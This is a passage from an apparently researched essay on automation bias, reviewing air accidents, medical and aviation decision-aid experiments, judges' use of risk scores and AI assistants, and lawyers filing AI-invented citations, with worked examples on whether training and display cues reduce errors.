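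For about 70 seconds, the crew wanted low power because they had joined the approach from above and had to descend and slow down at the same time. SKYbrary's *B738, vicinity Amsterdam Netherlands, 2009*, a summary of the official investigation, reports that the speed then dropped below the selected 144 knots while the crew was finishing the landing checklist. At 126 knots the speed display turned amber and flashed, but nobody responded. At 107 knots the control column shook to warn of an approaching stall. One pilot pushed the thrust levers forward, but the autothrottle pulled them back, and full power did not come until nine seconds after the warning.

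The investigators concluded that the crew continued an approach they should have abandoned at 1,000 feet, failed to notice the falling speed and then responded wrongly to the stall warning. A prompt response could still have prevented the crash. The investigators made 11 recommendations, including a better autothrottle, research on an audible low-speed warning and practice in recovering from stalls, but they did not ask airlines to teach pilots about over-reliance on automation.

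Boeing reminded crews to monitor their instruments carefully. Dekker objected that this advice amounts to telling pilots to distrust the machine and watch it more closely, while a single faulty sensor can still mislead the autothrottle. The crew's failure to notice the falling speed was mainly an omission error. Skitka's experiment with students gives Dekker some support, because neither an instruction to verify nor bias training reduced omission errors.

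### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 hit a seawall at San Francisco in clear weather, and three of its 291 passengers died. The pilot flying was an experienced captain new to the 777. His supervisor was on his first flight as an instructor, and a third pilot was observing.

The aircraft was too high, so the pilot selected an autopilot mode that he expected to bring it down faster. The aircraft began to climb instead because he had already set a higher target altitude. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which put the autothrottle into "hold", a mode that does not control speed. The word "HOLD" appeared on the displays, but none of the three pilots noticed it. The engines stayed at idle for 70 seconds. Nobody advanced the throttles until 28 seconds after the speed fell below the selected 137 knots.

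All three pilots told investigators that they had expected the autothrottle to engage by itself and maintain the speed. It normally does so when the aircraft gets too slow, but not in hold mode. Cox, who investigated the accident for the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), found that Boeing's manual was unclear about this exception. Asiana's training slides and simulator demonstration left it out. Many of Asiana's other 777 pilots did not know about it either.

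Yet one instructor had met the exception on his own flights and taught his students about it. He told investigators that the pilot flying had been one of them. His warning covered the specific weakness that led to the crash, which should be more useful than a general statement that automation can fail. It did not protect the pilot, but a single warning that the manuals and slides never repeated is weak training. Even if the pilot had remembered the exception, he could still have crashed if he did not notice that the autothrottle was in hold.

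The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) attributes the crash to the crew's mismanaged descent, the accidental loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and the late attempt to abandon the landing. It attributes the poor monitoring to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation, and lists inadequate training and documentation as contributing factors.

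A change in procedure could have prevented the crash without making anyone more vigilant. The pilots had two switches for the flight directors, which display steering guidance. If both had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have resumed control and held 137 knots. The four recommendations to Asiana in the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) included telling pilots to turn both switches off when they were not following that guidance and having them fly manually more often.

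### Confusion, inattention and lost skill

Neither crew understood what the autothrottle was doing, but that confusion is not automation bias. A Turkish Airlines pilot who fully understood the bias would still not have known which altimeter the autothrottle used. The display added to the confusion because "RETARD" could mean either of two modes, only one of which still protected the speed. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Boeing and Airbus designs and concludes that interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained pilots.

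The failure to monitor airspeed is closer to automation bias. Three pilots in each cockpit had the airspeed displayed in front of them and could have acted on it without knowing why the power was low. Having a second person watch did not help much in Skitka's experiment either. Dekker points out, however, that the Turkish Airlines crew wanted the aircraft to slow down, so the sign of trouble they had to notice was that it did not stop slowing.

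Lack of manual skill may partly explain both accidents. The Turkish Airlines crew recovered too slowly from the approaching stall. The Asiana pilot had not adjusted the trim, which relieves the force on the control column, and was already pulling with 15 to 20 pounds of force. When the falling speed raised this to 22 or 23 pounds, he could easily have missed the change. The NTSB thought that with more manual practice he would most likely have trimmed the aircraft, noticed the falling speed and added power. If so, practice flying by hand might also have helped him monitor the automation.

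### What the experiments left out

William Bramble, an NTSB human performance investigator, said that people monitor automation less as their manual workload increases, and that practice and training cannot easily eliminate this. He was citing decades of experiments to explain the crash, so his statement agrees with the laboratory research but does not independently confirm it. Dekker used similar research to explain the Amsterdam crash.

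The accidents involved conditions that short experiments seldom reproduce. The Asiana crew was flying at an hour when they would normally be asleep, and the pilot flying had slept too little beforehand. He was afraid of failing his training flight, and he and his instructor each thought it was the other's job to decide to abandon the landing. The investigators could not measure how much any of these factors contributed to the crash.

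Employers can also teach pilots to rely on automation in the way that warnings are meant to prevent. Asiana told its pilots to use as much automation as possible, from soon after take-off until near the end of the flight. Cox writes that the accident pilots had followed this policy throughout their careers and relied on automation "as they were taught". One instructor had given a warning, but the pilots had years of flights on which the policy had worked.

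### Electrocardiograms and prescribing software

Doctors face a similar problem when a computer misreads an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Lyell and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Bogun and colleagues, on misdiagnosed atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm), as evidence that doctors reading electrocardiograms make commission errors, meaning they follow incorrect automated advice. Measuring how much the computer contributed to the errors would require a comparison with unaided doctors.

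Prescribing software is one of the decision aids that clinicians encounter most often, but Lyell's group studied it in a simulation with 120 students, only seven of whom had previous training in such systems. The group reports that wrong alerts increased prescribing errors of all kinds by 86.6%. That figure compares total errors, 597 in 356 cases against 320 in 324 cases. Per case, the increase was about 70%. Correct alerts reduced errors per case by about 60%.

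On these figures, the software would have to be wrong in about 46% of cases before it caused more errors than it prevented. A hospital could therefore have good reason to keep software that regularly misleads its doctors. But the calculation treats all errors as equally serious, and a missed lethal drug interaction does far more harm than a wrongly withheld painkiller.

Interruptions had no detectable effect on automation bias in this experiment, but investigators of both air accidents thought that workload mattered. These findings are compatible because a pilot close to the ground cannot pause the approach, while an interrupted student could return to a half-finished prescription on the screen and had plenty of time to remember the next step.

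Lyell and colleagues judged that attempts to counter automation bias had little success. That judgment understates the results of some studies they cite, such as those on accountability and on seeing an aid fail. They cite the small study of bias training with professional pilots, but not the student experiment, which had a better result.

They add that more accurate software can make the problem worse, because people become less able to catch its remaining errors. A hospital that improves its alerts may therefore need to do more to keep its doctors checking, even as the total number of errors falls.

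### Rules and habits

Pilots do not always follow rules they know. Turkish Airlines' manual required crews to call out changes in the automation's mode, which would have drawn attention to the "RETARD" mode. SKYbrary reports that the cockpit recording contained no such calls. Some of the airline's other 737 pilots told investigators that they called out the changes, and others said they checked them silently. Most of those who called them out had previously flown Airbus aircraft, whose manuals require it. Boeing's manual described it only as good practice.

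Habits from an earlier aircraft may thus have influenced these pilots more than their current employer's written rule did. The interviews cannot show whether the silent pilots really checked. The pilots in Mosier's simulator study also described a sound rule about engine fires after they had all broken it.

An informed user may recognise his own over-reliance and carry on. Jon McNeill, then president of the carmaker Tesla, tested the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system in 2016. Kahn and colleagues quote an email in which he wrote that he had missed motorway exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls, adding "I know, I know, not a recommended use". One executive's email is little evidence of how common this is, but he clearly knew that he was relying on the system too much.

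### The accidents that did not happen

All airline pilots receive some training in automation, so every airline accident involves a trained crew, however well the training works. Suppose an autothrottle fault occurs on 1,000 flights and every crew that misses it crashes. If untrained crews would miss it on 50 flights and trained crews miss it on ten, the training prevents 40 crashes. Accident investigators would see only the other ten, all with trained crews. To estimate the benefit, they would need to know how often trained crews caught the fault and how often similar crews without the training would have caught it.

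Crews often don't report such faults. Three of the 11 recommendations after the Amsterdam crash aimed to get pilots, technicians and airlines to report more. In January 2021, a Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737 crashed near Jakarta, killing all 62 people on board. Its data recorder showed seven earlier cases in which the autothrottle had left the engines at uneven power. According to SKYbrary's *B735, en-route, north northwest of Jakarta Indonesia, 2021*, no pilot had entered any of them in the aircraft's technical log. None of those seven flights crashed, because either a pilot noticed or the autothrottle disconnected in time.

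Even a thorough investigation may not establish what a crew was thinking. SKYbrary's summary calls the Turkish Airlines approach rushed, but Dekker, who analysed the flight for the Dutch Safety Board, found no persuasive evidence that it was. The Indonesian investigators wrote only that complacency "might have" reduced the Sriwijaya pilots' monitoring. Reuters' *2021 Sriwijaya air crash* reports that the investigators struggled to analyse the situation in the cockpit because the recorder had not captured the captain's voice.

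That captain had also commanded one of the seven earlier flights. On that flight, ten months before the crash, uneven engine power rolled the same aircraft up to 41 degrees to the left. He had experienced a real failure of the kind that trainers stage in a simulator. It is not known whether he recognised it as an autothrottle fault, and without an instructor to explain what had happened, he may have learned nothing from it.

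## Measures that act at the moment of decision

Training helps only if people remember it when the machine is wrong, which may be months later and in the middle of other work. Designers and employers can instead change what people see or do each time they receive advice. In Skitka's experiment with students, a simple change of this kind, showing the word "Verify" beside every directive, had no significant effect. The prompt looked the same whether the directive was right or wrong, so it didn't help students decide which ones to check.

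### A traffic light beside the diagnosis

A prompt might work better if it singled out doubtful advice. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. All 72 physicians already had AI-literacy training, so the trial measured what a change to the display adds to it. The physicians judged six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, but three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

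One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues. The top of the panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions, and each recommendation below it had its own accuracy rating and a red, orange or green light.

According to the trial's registration, the colour of the light depended on three language models, one of them GPT-5.1 itself, which each generated a confidence score for the recommendation. The light was red if their average score was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%. If the usual accuracy were 90%, for example, an average of 88% would produce a red light and 92% an orange one.

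Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher over the six cases (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole benefit came from the three cases with errors, they scored about 15 points higher on those. In Qazi's first trial, planted errors had lowered trained doctors' scores by 14 points over six cases, so the cues may have recovered about half of a loss of that size. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different doctors and different versions of ChatGPT. The confidence interval is also wide, ranging from a tenth of the loss to nearly all of it.

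The average of 7.6 points may also be a net result, since a red or orange light could have helped some physicians reject wrong advice while making others reject correct advice.

Everyone in the second group saw both cues, so the trial cannot show which one worked. This matters because any hospital could display the accuracy figure, a fallibility warning with a number, at almost no cost, whereas the traffic light requires three more models to assess every recommendation. Separating the two effects would take four groups of physicians: one shown neither cue, one shown only the accuracy figure, one shown only the traffic light, and one shown both.

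### Ice on the aircraft

An older experiment with pilots nearly makes that comparison. It followed an experiment reported in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001), which measured how much harm wrong advice does when ice forms on an aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who acts on the wrong diagnosis can make the problem worse.

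Sarter and Schroeder had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display, which describes the icing problem, and nine had a command display, which tells the pilot what to do. Both displays helped when they were accurate. Pilots whose display was inaccurate did worse than those with no aid, especially if they had the command display or faced an unfamiliar kind of icing. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

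McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether pilots could cope better with a fallible icing aid if they knew its level of confidence. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated measure of its confidence.

The pilots with updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response was not working. The other pilots knew the aid's overall reliability, so the benefit must have come from the updates. This makes it more likely that the case-by-case rating, rather than the general accuracy figure, produced most of the effect in Qazi's trial.

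Good ratings also make checking cheaper, because a doctor can spend most of her time on the few recommendations with a red light.

### When the rating is wrong

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) notes that displaying a model's confidence has repeatedly helped people rely on the model appropriately. It adds that this depends on well-calibrated ratings, which are often difficult to achieve because models can be wrong with high confidence.

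A green light on a wrong diagnosis could do more harm than no light, since the doctor then has two reasons to believe the diagnosis. A red light on a correct diagnosis encourages algorithm aversion. A doctor who gets used to checking only the red cases will miss any errors the rating doesn't flag. This resembles an omission error, except that she fails to act because a second machine, which checks the first, gave no warning.

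Accurate ratings may have been unusually easy to produce in Qazi's trial because the researchers planted the errors. GPT-5.1 might have diagnosed those cases correctly on its own, and could therefore have given the altered recommendations a low rating. In a clinic, a wrong recommendation usually means that the model itself has failed on the case, and it may then rate its own mistake highly. The other two raters, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, may fail on the same difficult cases, which would make the light least reliable on the cases where doctors most need it. A trial using the models' own errors would test this, especially if it compared wrong advice that got a red light with wrong advice that got an orange or green light.

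### Answering for the decision

Employers can also change what people expect to happen after they decide, without changing the display. In an experiment published by Skitka's group in 2000, accountability reduced both omission and commission errors among 181 non-pilots. Bias training had reduced only commission errors. Perhaps accountability did more because it gave people a reason to keep watching the instruments even when the aid gave no prompt.

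Accountability did not work as well with professionals. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more often and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this link only when they went back over the data, and it may just mean that careful pilots check more and feel more responsible.

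Professional pilots are already accountable to an employer and a regulator for their flights, so being accountable to an experimenter as well probably adds little. Every pilot in this study shut down the engine after the false fire alarm, so neither the accountability the experimenters imposed nor the accountability some pilots felt protected anyone from that error.

Accountability may even increase deference to software if the employer checks whether staff followed it. Doctors who use NarxCare, for example, have to answer for departing from its recommendations.

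### Deciding before seeing the advice

A radiologist who records her own opinion before she sees the software's label can tell afterwards how much the label changed her opinion. She cannot learn this from knowing about the bias in general. She also knows when the software disagrees with her, which gives her a reason to look at the evidence again.

Having radiologists examine the whole scan before the software marks anything might also help with omission errors, because they cannot treat the absence of a mark as a reason to skip a region.

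*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's department of biomedical informatics, describes a study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, that tested the order of presentation. Nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning. With these explanations, laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing explanation for a wrong diagnosis, though medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

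The physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment, particularly if it came with an explanation. Xuhai Xu, who led the study, called this a form of automation bias. However, a doctor who defers more also accepts more correct advice, so this finding alone does not show that seeing the suggestion first harms patients.

Doctors who decide before seeing an AI's advice can still abandon a correct answer. The physicians in Chanda's dermatology study and the medical students studied by Hayden and colleagues all answered before they consulted the AI, yet some in each group switched from a better answer to a worse one. Neither study had a group that saw the advice first, so we cannot tell from them how many errors answering first prevented.

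Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing. Other versions make people wait before the recommendation appears or before they can move on to the next task. According to the research that Zhang and colleagues review, these steps are effective but make the system less pleasant to use. They also withhold help while people form their first opinion, which is when a doctor with a difficult case may want it most. A doctor who finds the step tiresome can type in a hasty guess and wait for the machine's answer, leaving her employer with a record of an independent judgment she never really made.

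If recording a first opinion takes 30 seconds, a doctor who consults an aid 60 times a day spends half an hour recording first opinions. The extra time may be reasonable for cancer diagnoses but not for routine repeat prescriptions.

### Information instead of a recommendation

Designers can avoid some of these costs by helping people earlier, before they have a decision to make. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had to choose an airport when they could not reach their destination. A tablet showed all of them a map and a table of nearby airports, with the weather, runway conditions and remaining fuel for each. There were four versions of the system, with eight pilots using each:

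- The basic version gave no further help.
- The recommendation version suggested up to three airports once an emergency had occurred.
- The continuous version highlighted possible problems at nearby airports during normal flight as well as in the emergency, but never recommended one.
- The combined version gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

In the most revealing scenario, a power failure closed Hamburg airport about an hour before the pilots were due to land there, and the system recommended diverting to Hanover. Hanover is the usual alternative, but every other aircraft bound for Hamburg might go there too, and the system did not take traffic into account. The researchers counted how many pilots chose Hanover without thinking about traffic.

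| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Basic | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendation | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous | 4 of 8 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 |

The researchers had told the pilots that the AI did not account for anything missing from the table and encouraged them to think beyond what they saw. This was more useful than a general warning that the system could be wrong, because it identified the kind of information the system lacked. Six of the eight pilots with recommendations still overlooked the traffic. Two of the three who set the recommendations aside and thought about the problem for themselves considered it.

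Only the difference between the recommendation and basic versions was statistically significant. The study doesn't establish that continuous support is safer than recommendations, because four out of eight pilots is too close to six out of eight. The comparison also rests on a single decision by each pilot. In another scenario, where a passenger had a heart attack, all but one of the 32 pilots chose the same airport whichever version they had.

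The continuous version caused an unexpected problem by marking slightly wet runways in red, including the one at Berlin, a good alternative to Hanover. Pilots with the basic version mentioned the wet runway briefly or not at all. Many of those with an AI version agreed that the wet runway was harmless but still found the red hard to ignore, and one said the red was why he had looked at Hanover. A traffic-light rating on a medical diagnosis could influence doctors in the same way, even when they know the colour is wrong.

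After an engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided about 85 to 119 seconds faster than pilots with the basic version, but those with recommendations alone were the slowest of the three AI groups. In the medical emergency, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, although chance could explain this difference. Many pilots with the combined version had already worked out during normal flight where they would go in an emergency, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. Pilots who first saw a recommendation in the emergency had to check it from scratch.

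Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or asked for them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful, some because they felt excluded from the decision. All the pilots accepted the highlights, though seven stressed that highlights are useful only if they make sense. An airline that replaced recommendations with continuous support might therefore meet less resistance than one that made pilots wait for advice.

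### When people reject good advice

Measures against automation bias usually aim to make people resist wrong advice, but many people already resist correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young members of the public from nine countries who had attended university. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They gave an answer, saw advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

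| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

The table greatly overstates how often cadets rejected correct advice. About half of the advice was correct, so 229 rejections would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. That is hard to believe of people who had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice. The 229 apparently include rounds in which a cadet's first answer already matched the advice, so there was nothing to reject.

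If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as their answers in practice, about 199 of the 229 were agreements and only about 30 were real rejections, compared with 20 cases of following wrong advice. Members of the public had identified 52% of the aircraft correctly in practice, so the same assumption gives about 304 real rejections, compared with 143 cases of following wrong advice. Rejecting good advice was therefore probably still more common than following wrong advice, clearly among the public but only slightly among the cadets.

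Kahn and colleagues concluded that cadets and the public were about equally averse to correct advice. With the correction, however, and on the same assumptions, the cadets rejected about half of the correct advice that contradicted them, while the public rejected about four fifths. The cadets may therefore have been better at accepting good advice as well as resisting bad advice.

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' military and AI education may explain why they followed wrong advice less often than the public, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets also had higher practice scores and took the survey three years later. After adjustment for practice scores, background in AI and other differences, cadets followed the AI in 8.3% of the rounds in which it was wrong, and the public in 18.2%. But background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice, so AI knowledge probably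 does not explain the difference.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' behaviour as a sign of good calibration. But the researchers randomised whether the advice was correct, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. Believing such labels makes sense if they are usually accurate, but people who do so will also respond to misleading ones.

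### A case in which scepticism lowers accuracy

Suppose doctors record their own diagnoses in 1,000 cases before seeing an AI's. The doctors' diagnoses are right in 80% of cases and the AI's in 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are then right in 720 cases and both wrong in 20. Only the AI is right in 180 cases, and only the doctors are right in 80.

At first, doctors adopt the AI's answer in 60% of the cases where only the AI is right, and keep their own in 70% of the cases where only they are right. After they take a course that makes them more sceptical, the first figure falls to 45% and the second rises to 90%.

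| Correct final diagnoses | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Both right at first (720 cases) | 720 | 720 |
| Only the AI right (180 cases) | 108 | 81 |
| Only the doctor right (80 cases) | 56 | 72 |
| Both wrong (20 cases) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 884 | 873 |

The course cuts the number of correct diagnoses that doctors abandon from 24 to 8. But the doctors also leave 27 more of their own mistakes uncorrected, so they make 11 more errors overall.

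The result depends on how accurate the AI is. If it were right in only 70% of cases, the same changes in behaviour would produce 27 more correct diagnoses instead of 11 fewer. A training course that suits today's software could therefore do harm after an update makes it more accurate. A hospital can revise an accuracy figure on a screen the day the software changes, but would have to retrain its doctors to change how sceptical they are.

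## Evidence on judges, lawyers and officials

Judges and lawyers spend much of their working lives testing other people's claims, so they might be better than doctors or pilots at catching a machine's mistakes. To find out, researchers would have to give them AI research or drafts with planted errors, as Qazi's group did with doctors, and train only some of them beforehand. Research on legal AI has mostly measured how good the tools are rather than how often lawyers accept wrong answers from them. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) surveys studies of made-up answers from general-purpose models, errors in commercial research tools, preferences between AI and human answers, and AI's ability to check citations. Most of the evidence on legal professionals comes from field studies, court records and experiments on related biases.

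### Training judges to use an AI assistant

One large experiment compared judges with different training. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Ash, Mehmood and Goessmann built JudgeGPT, an AI assistant for Pakistan's trial courts, and randomly assigned 1,559 judges to three groups. The first group received the assistant and training in how to use it, the second received the assistant and general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training. Ash describes the training in the tool as a nine-hour course on its capacities and limitations, which makes it a form of AI-literacy training.

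The course greatly increased use of the assistant. According to *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), judges who took it sent an average of 212 prompts during the study, compared with 25 for judges with the assistant and general training. If the AI were wrong equally often for both groups, the judges who took the course would see more wrong answers and would have to accept them about 88% less often to make the same number of errors.

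However, the AI was probably not wrong equally often. The course seems to have steered judges away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are hard to check, and towards tasks such as improving a text. A judge can see at once whether a rewritten paragraph still means what she intended. Training may therefore reduce errors by changing what people use AI for, even if it doesn't make them better at spotting its mistakes.

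Access to the assistant did not seem to lower the quality of judgments. Appeals fell slightly, and when the language model GPT-5-mini compared judgments by the same judge from before and after training, it rated the later one better 59% of the time. But a language model may simply rate prose higher when another language model has polished it. These averages could also hide errors, as the average did in Skitka's first experiment. To measure automation bias, the researchers would have to count how many of the assistant's wrong answers judges accepted.

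### Risk scores that judges often ignore

Judges who receive risk scores, which predict how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date, often depart from them. This seems to be evidence against automation bias. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but deviated systematically from the recommendations. An earlier version of the paper reported longer sentences for defendants with high scores and shorter ones for those with low scores, though judges appeared to use the scores less over time. The scores did not detectably improve public safety.

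Some of these deviations may have been deliberate and reasonable, since even an accurate prediction of reoffending doesn't determine what sentence is just. A judge might give a young defendant a shorter sentence because she considers him less to blame, even if his age raises his predicted risk.

Bail decisions are a cleaner test because judges must by law consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. For most of these judges, the overrides were no better than random.

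A judge who often overrides an algorithm may look independent and still repeat most of its errors. Suppose the algorithm makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 150 are wrong, and a judge overrides 200 at random. She will correct about 30 of the wrong recommendations and follow the other 120, or 80% of the algorithm's errors. She will also reverse about 170 correct recommendations, so the total number of errors will nearly double, from 150 to about 290.

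Judges may also follow a recommendation because it protects them. Albright, an economist, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation reduces a judge's liability for mistakes. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the system recommended release.

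A judge who follows recommendations for self-protection, as some doctors follow NarxCare to protect their licences, would still have that motive after a course on automation bias. But Albright measured how much the recommendations influenced judges, not how much harm the wrong ones did, and some of the additional lenient decisions were presumably right.

Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions in eight American jurisdictions and found that the officers who administer risk assessments can override them too, so a judge who agrees with a recommendation may be deferring partly to a colleague. A study's design can also affect its result. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models how the same judge might respond differently to a score depending on how researchers set up the experiment.

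### Officials who follow some advice and reject the rest

For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed public officials who used algorithmic tools. Most said they combined the tool with their own judgment. Ignoring it was less common, and deferring to it was rare. However, interviews are weak evidence of how often people defer, because people may defer without noticing, like the pilots with phantom memories of an engine fire.

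In two experiments on public-sector decisions, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They showed no sign of deferring more to the algorithm than to the expert. But in the second experiment, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

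The algorithm and the expert may have misled people equally, so comparing them does not show that wrong predictions were harmless. The second experiment also points to a risk in training. Officials who have learned to question software may do so mostly when it contradicts their prejudices, and accept the errors that agree with them.

Child welfare provides a rare example of professionals catching a tool's errors in real work. Call workers had a risk score to help them screen reports about children, and the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. Their decisions changed markedly after the tool arrived, so they were not just ignoring it, but they appropriately overrode its recommendation in many of the cases where the score was wrong. Their reliance on the tool was better calibrated than that of the bail judges, but we cannot credit training for this without a comparison of trained and untrained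 workers.

### Judges who could not disregard what they knew

An older series of experiments tested informed legal professionals on tasks that involved no automation. American courts generally presume that judges can ignore inadmissible evidence. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski gave judges such information and tested whether it affected their decisions (*Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, 2005).

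The judges often had difficulty disregarding inadmissible information, including a party's demands in settlement talks, a privileged conversation between a lawyer and a client, the sexual history of an alleged rape victim, a plaintiff's criminal record, and information that the government had promised not to use at sentencing. The effect persisted even when the experimenters reminded the judges that the information was inadmissible, or when the judges had ruled it inadmissible themselves.

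In other situations, the judges did manage to disregard what they had been told to ignore. Among those who had heard a statement obtained in violation of the defendant's right to a lawyer, 20.7% convicted, compared with 17.7% of those who had not, a difference that chance could explain. Judges also managed to ignore what the police had found in a search when deciding whether the police had had sufficient grounds for it. So judges' ability to disregard information depends on the kind of information and the decision they are making.

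These judges knew exactly which piece of information to ignore, and the law obliged them to ignore it. No general course on automation bias can provide those advantages. A judge reading an AI's draft does not know which sentence is wrong, if any. In Wilson and Brekke's terms, the judges had awareness and presumably motivation, but not enough control over their own thinking.

The comparison is limited because inadmissible information is often true and relevant, which makes it hard to ignore, whereas an invented court decision stops being persuasive as soon as someone looks it up. The experiments are therefore more informative about advice that a judge cannot check, such as a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also have no equivalent of an omission error, because the judges only had to ignore information they had seen and did not have to notice anything they had missed.

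Research on jurors gives similar results. Temple Law's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* quotes a review which found that inadmissible evidence still had a small but robust effect on verdicts after a judge told jurors to disregard it. When the evidence favoured the prosecution, instructions that gave no reason worked less well. Legal training does not protect judges from other biases either. *Man and machine* (2026) lists experiments in which judges showed confirmation bias, anchoring and hindsight bias.

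### Invented citations

A lawyer who files a brief citing a case that an AI made up has made a commission error, since she could have looked the case up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who tracks court decisions about material made up by AI, had identified 2,334 such decisions by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most of them involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), so the total greatly overstates the number of professionals who made the error.

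It also leaves out errors that no court noticed, because Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate British list, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). He thinks there may be many more, because many lower-court decisions go unpublished.

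The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, followed by 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth. He mainly credits better AI models and tools. If he is right, the decline is only weak evidence that lawyers have become more careful.

Part of the decline may also disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. His 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. But the database contained only 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). If the quarterly figures go by the date of each decision, he has since added about 230 older cases, which raised the December total by roughly a third. The third quarter would need only 23% more cases to match the first quarter's current figure.

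Warnings did not end the problem. In early cases, lawyers often said they had not known that an AI could invent a case. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that this defence has been much weaker since 2024, when several bar associations told lawyers to understand AI's limitations before using it. Yet about 90% of the 712 decisions came in 2025. Many more people were using AI by then, so the rate of errors among warned lawyers may still have fallen. The database, like the record of air accidents, leaves out the errors that warnings prevented.

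A warning about invented cases may also fail to help people catch other mistakes. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), American public defenders said that misleading summaries of real cases were harder to notice than obviously wrong citations. AI systems had the same difficulty in a test described in *From Process to Evidence*, where they searched legal briefs for planted errors. They reliably found non-existent cases but not misdescribed ones, and the system that found the most errors (83%) flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones.

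John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested three AI systems on 60 cases in Indian contract law. Confident errors made up 31.7% of Meta AI's answers, 15.0% of Perplexity's and 6.7% of ChatGPT's, and Meta AI frequently applied rules that had since been amended. The researchers also reported that 81.6% of the people they surveyed knew that submitting invented cases could put them in contempt of court. A student who knows this might check that a case exists but still rely on an outdated rule. Similarly, the Berlin students became wary of missed alarms but no more careful with diagnoses.

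### Errors after a warning

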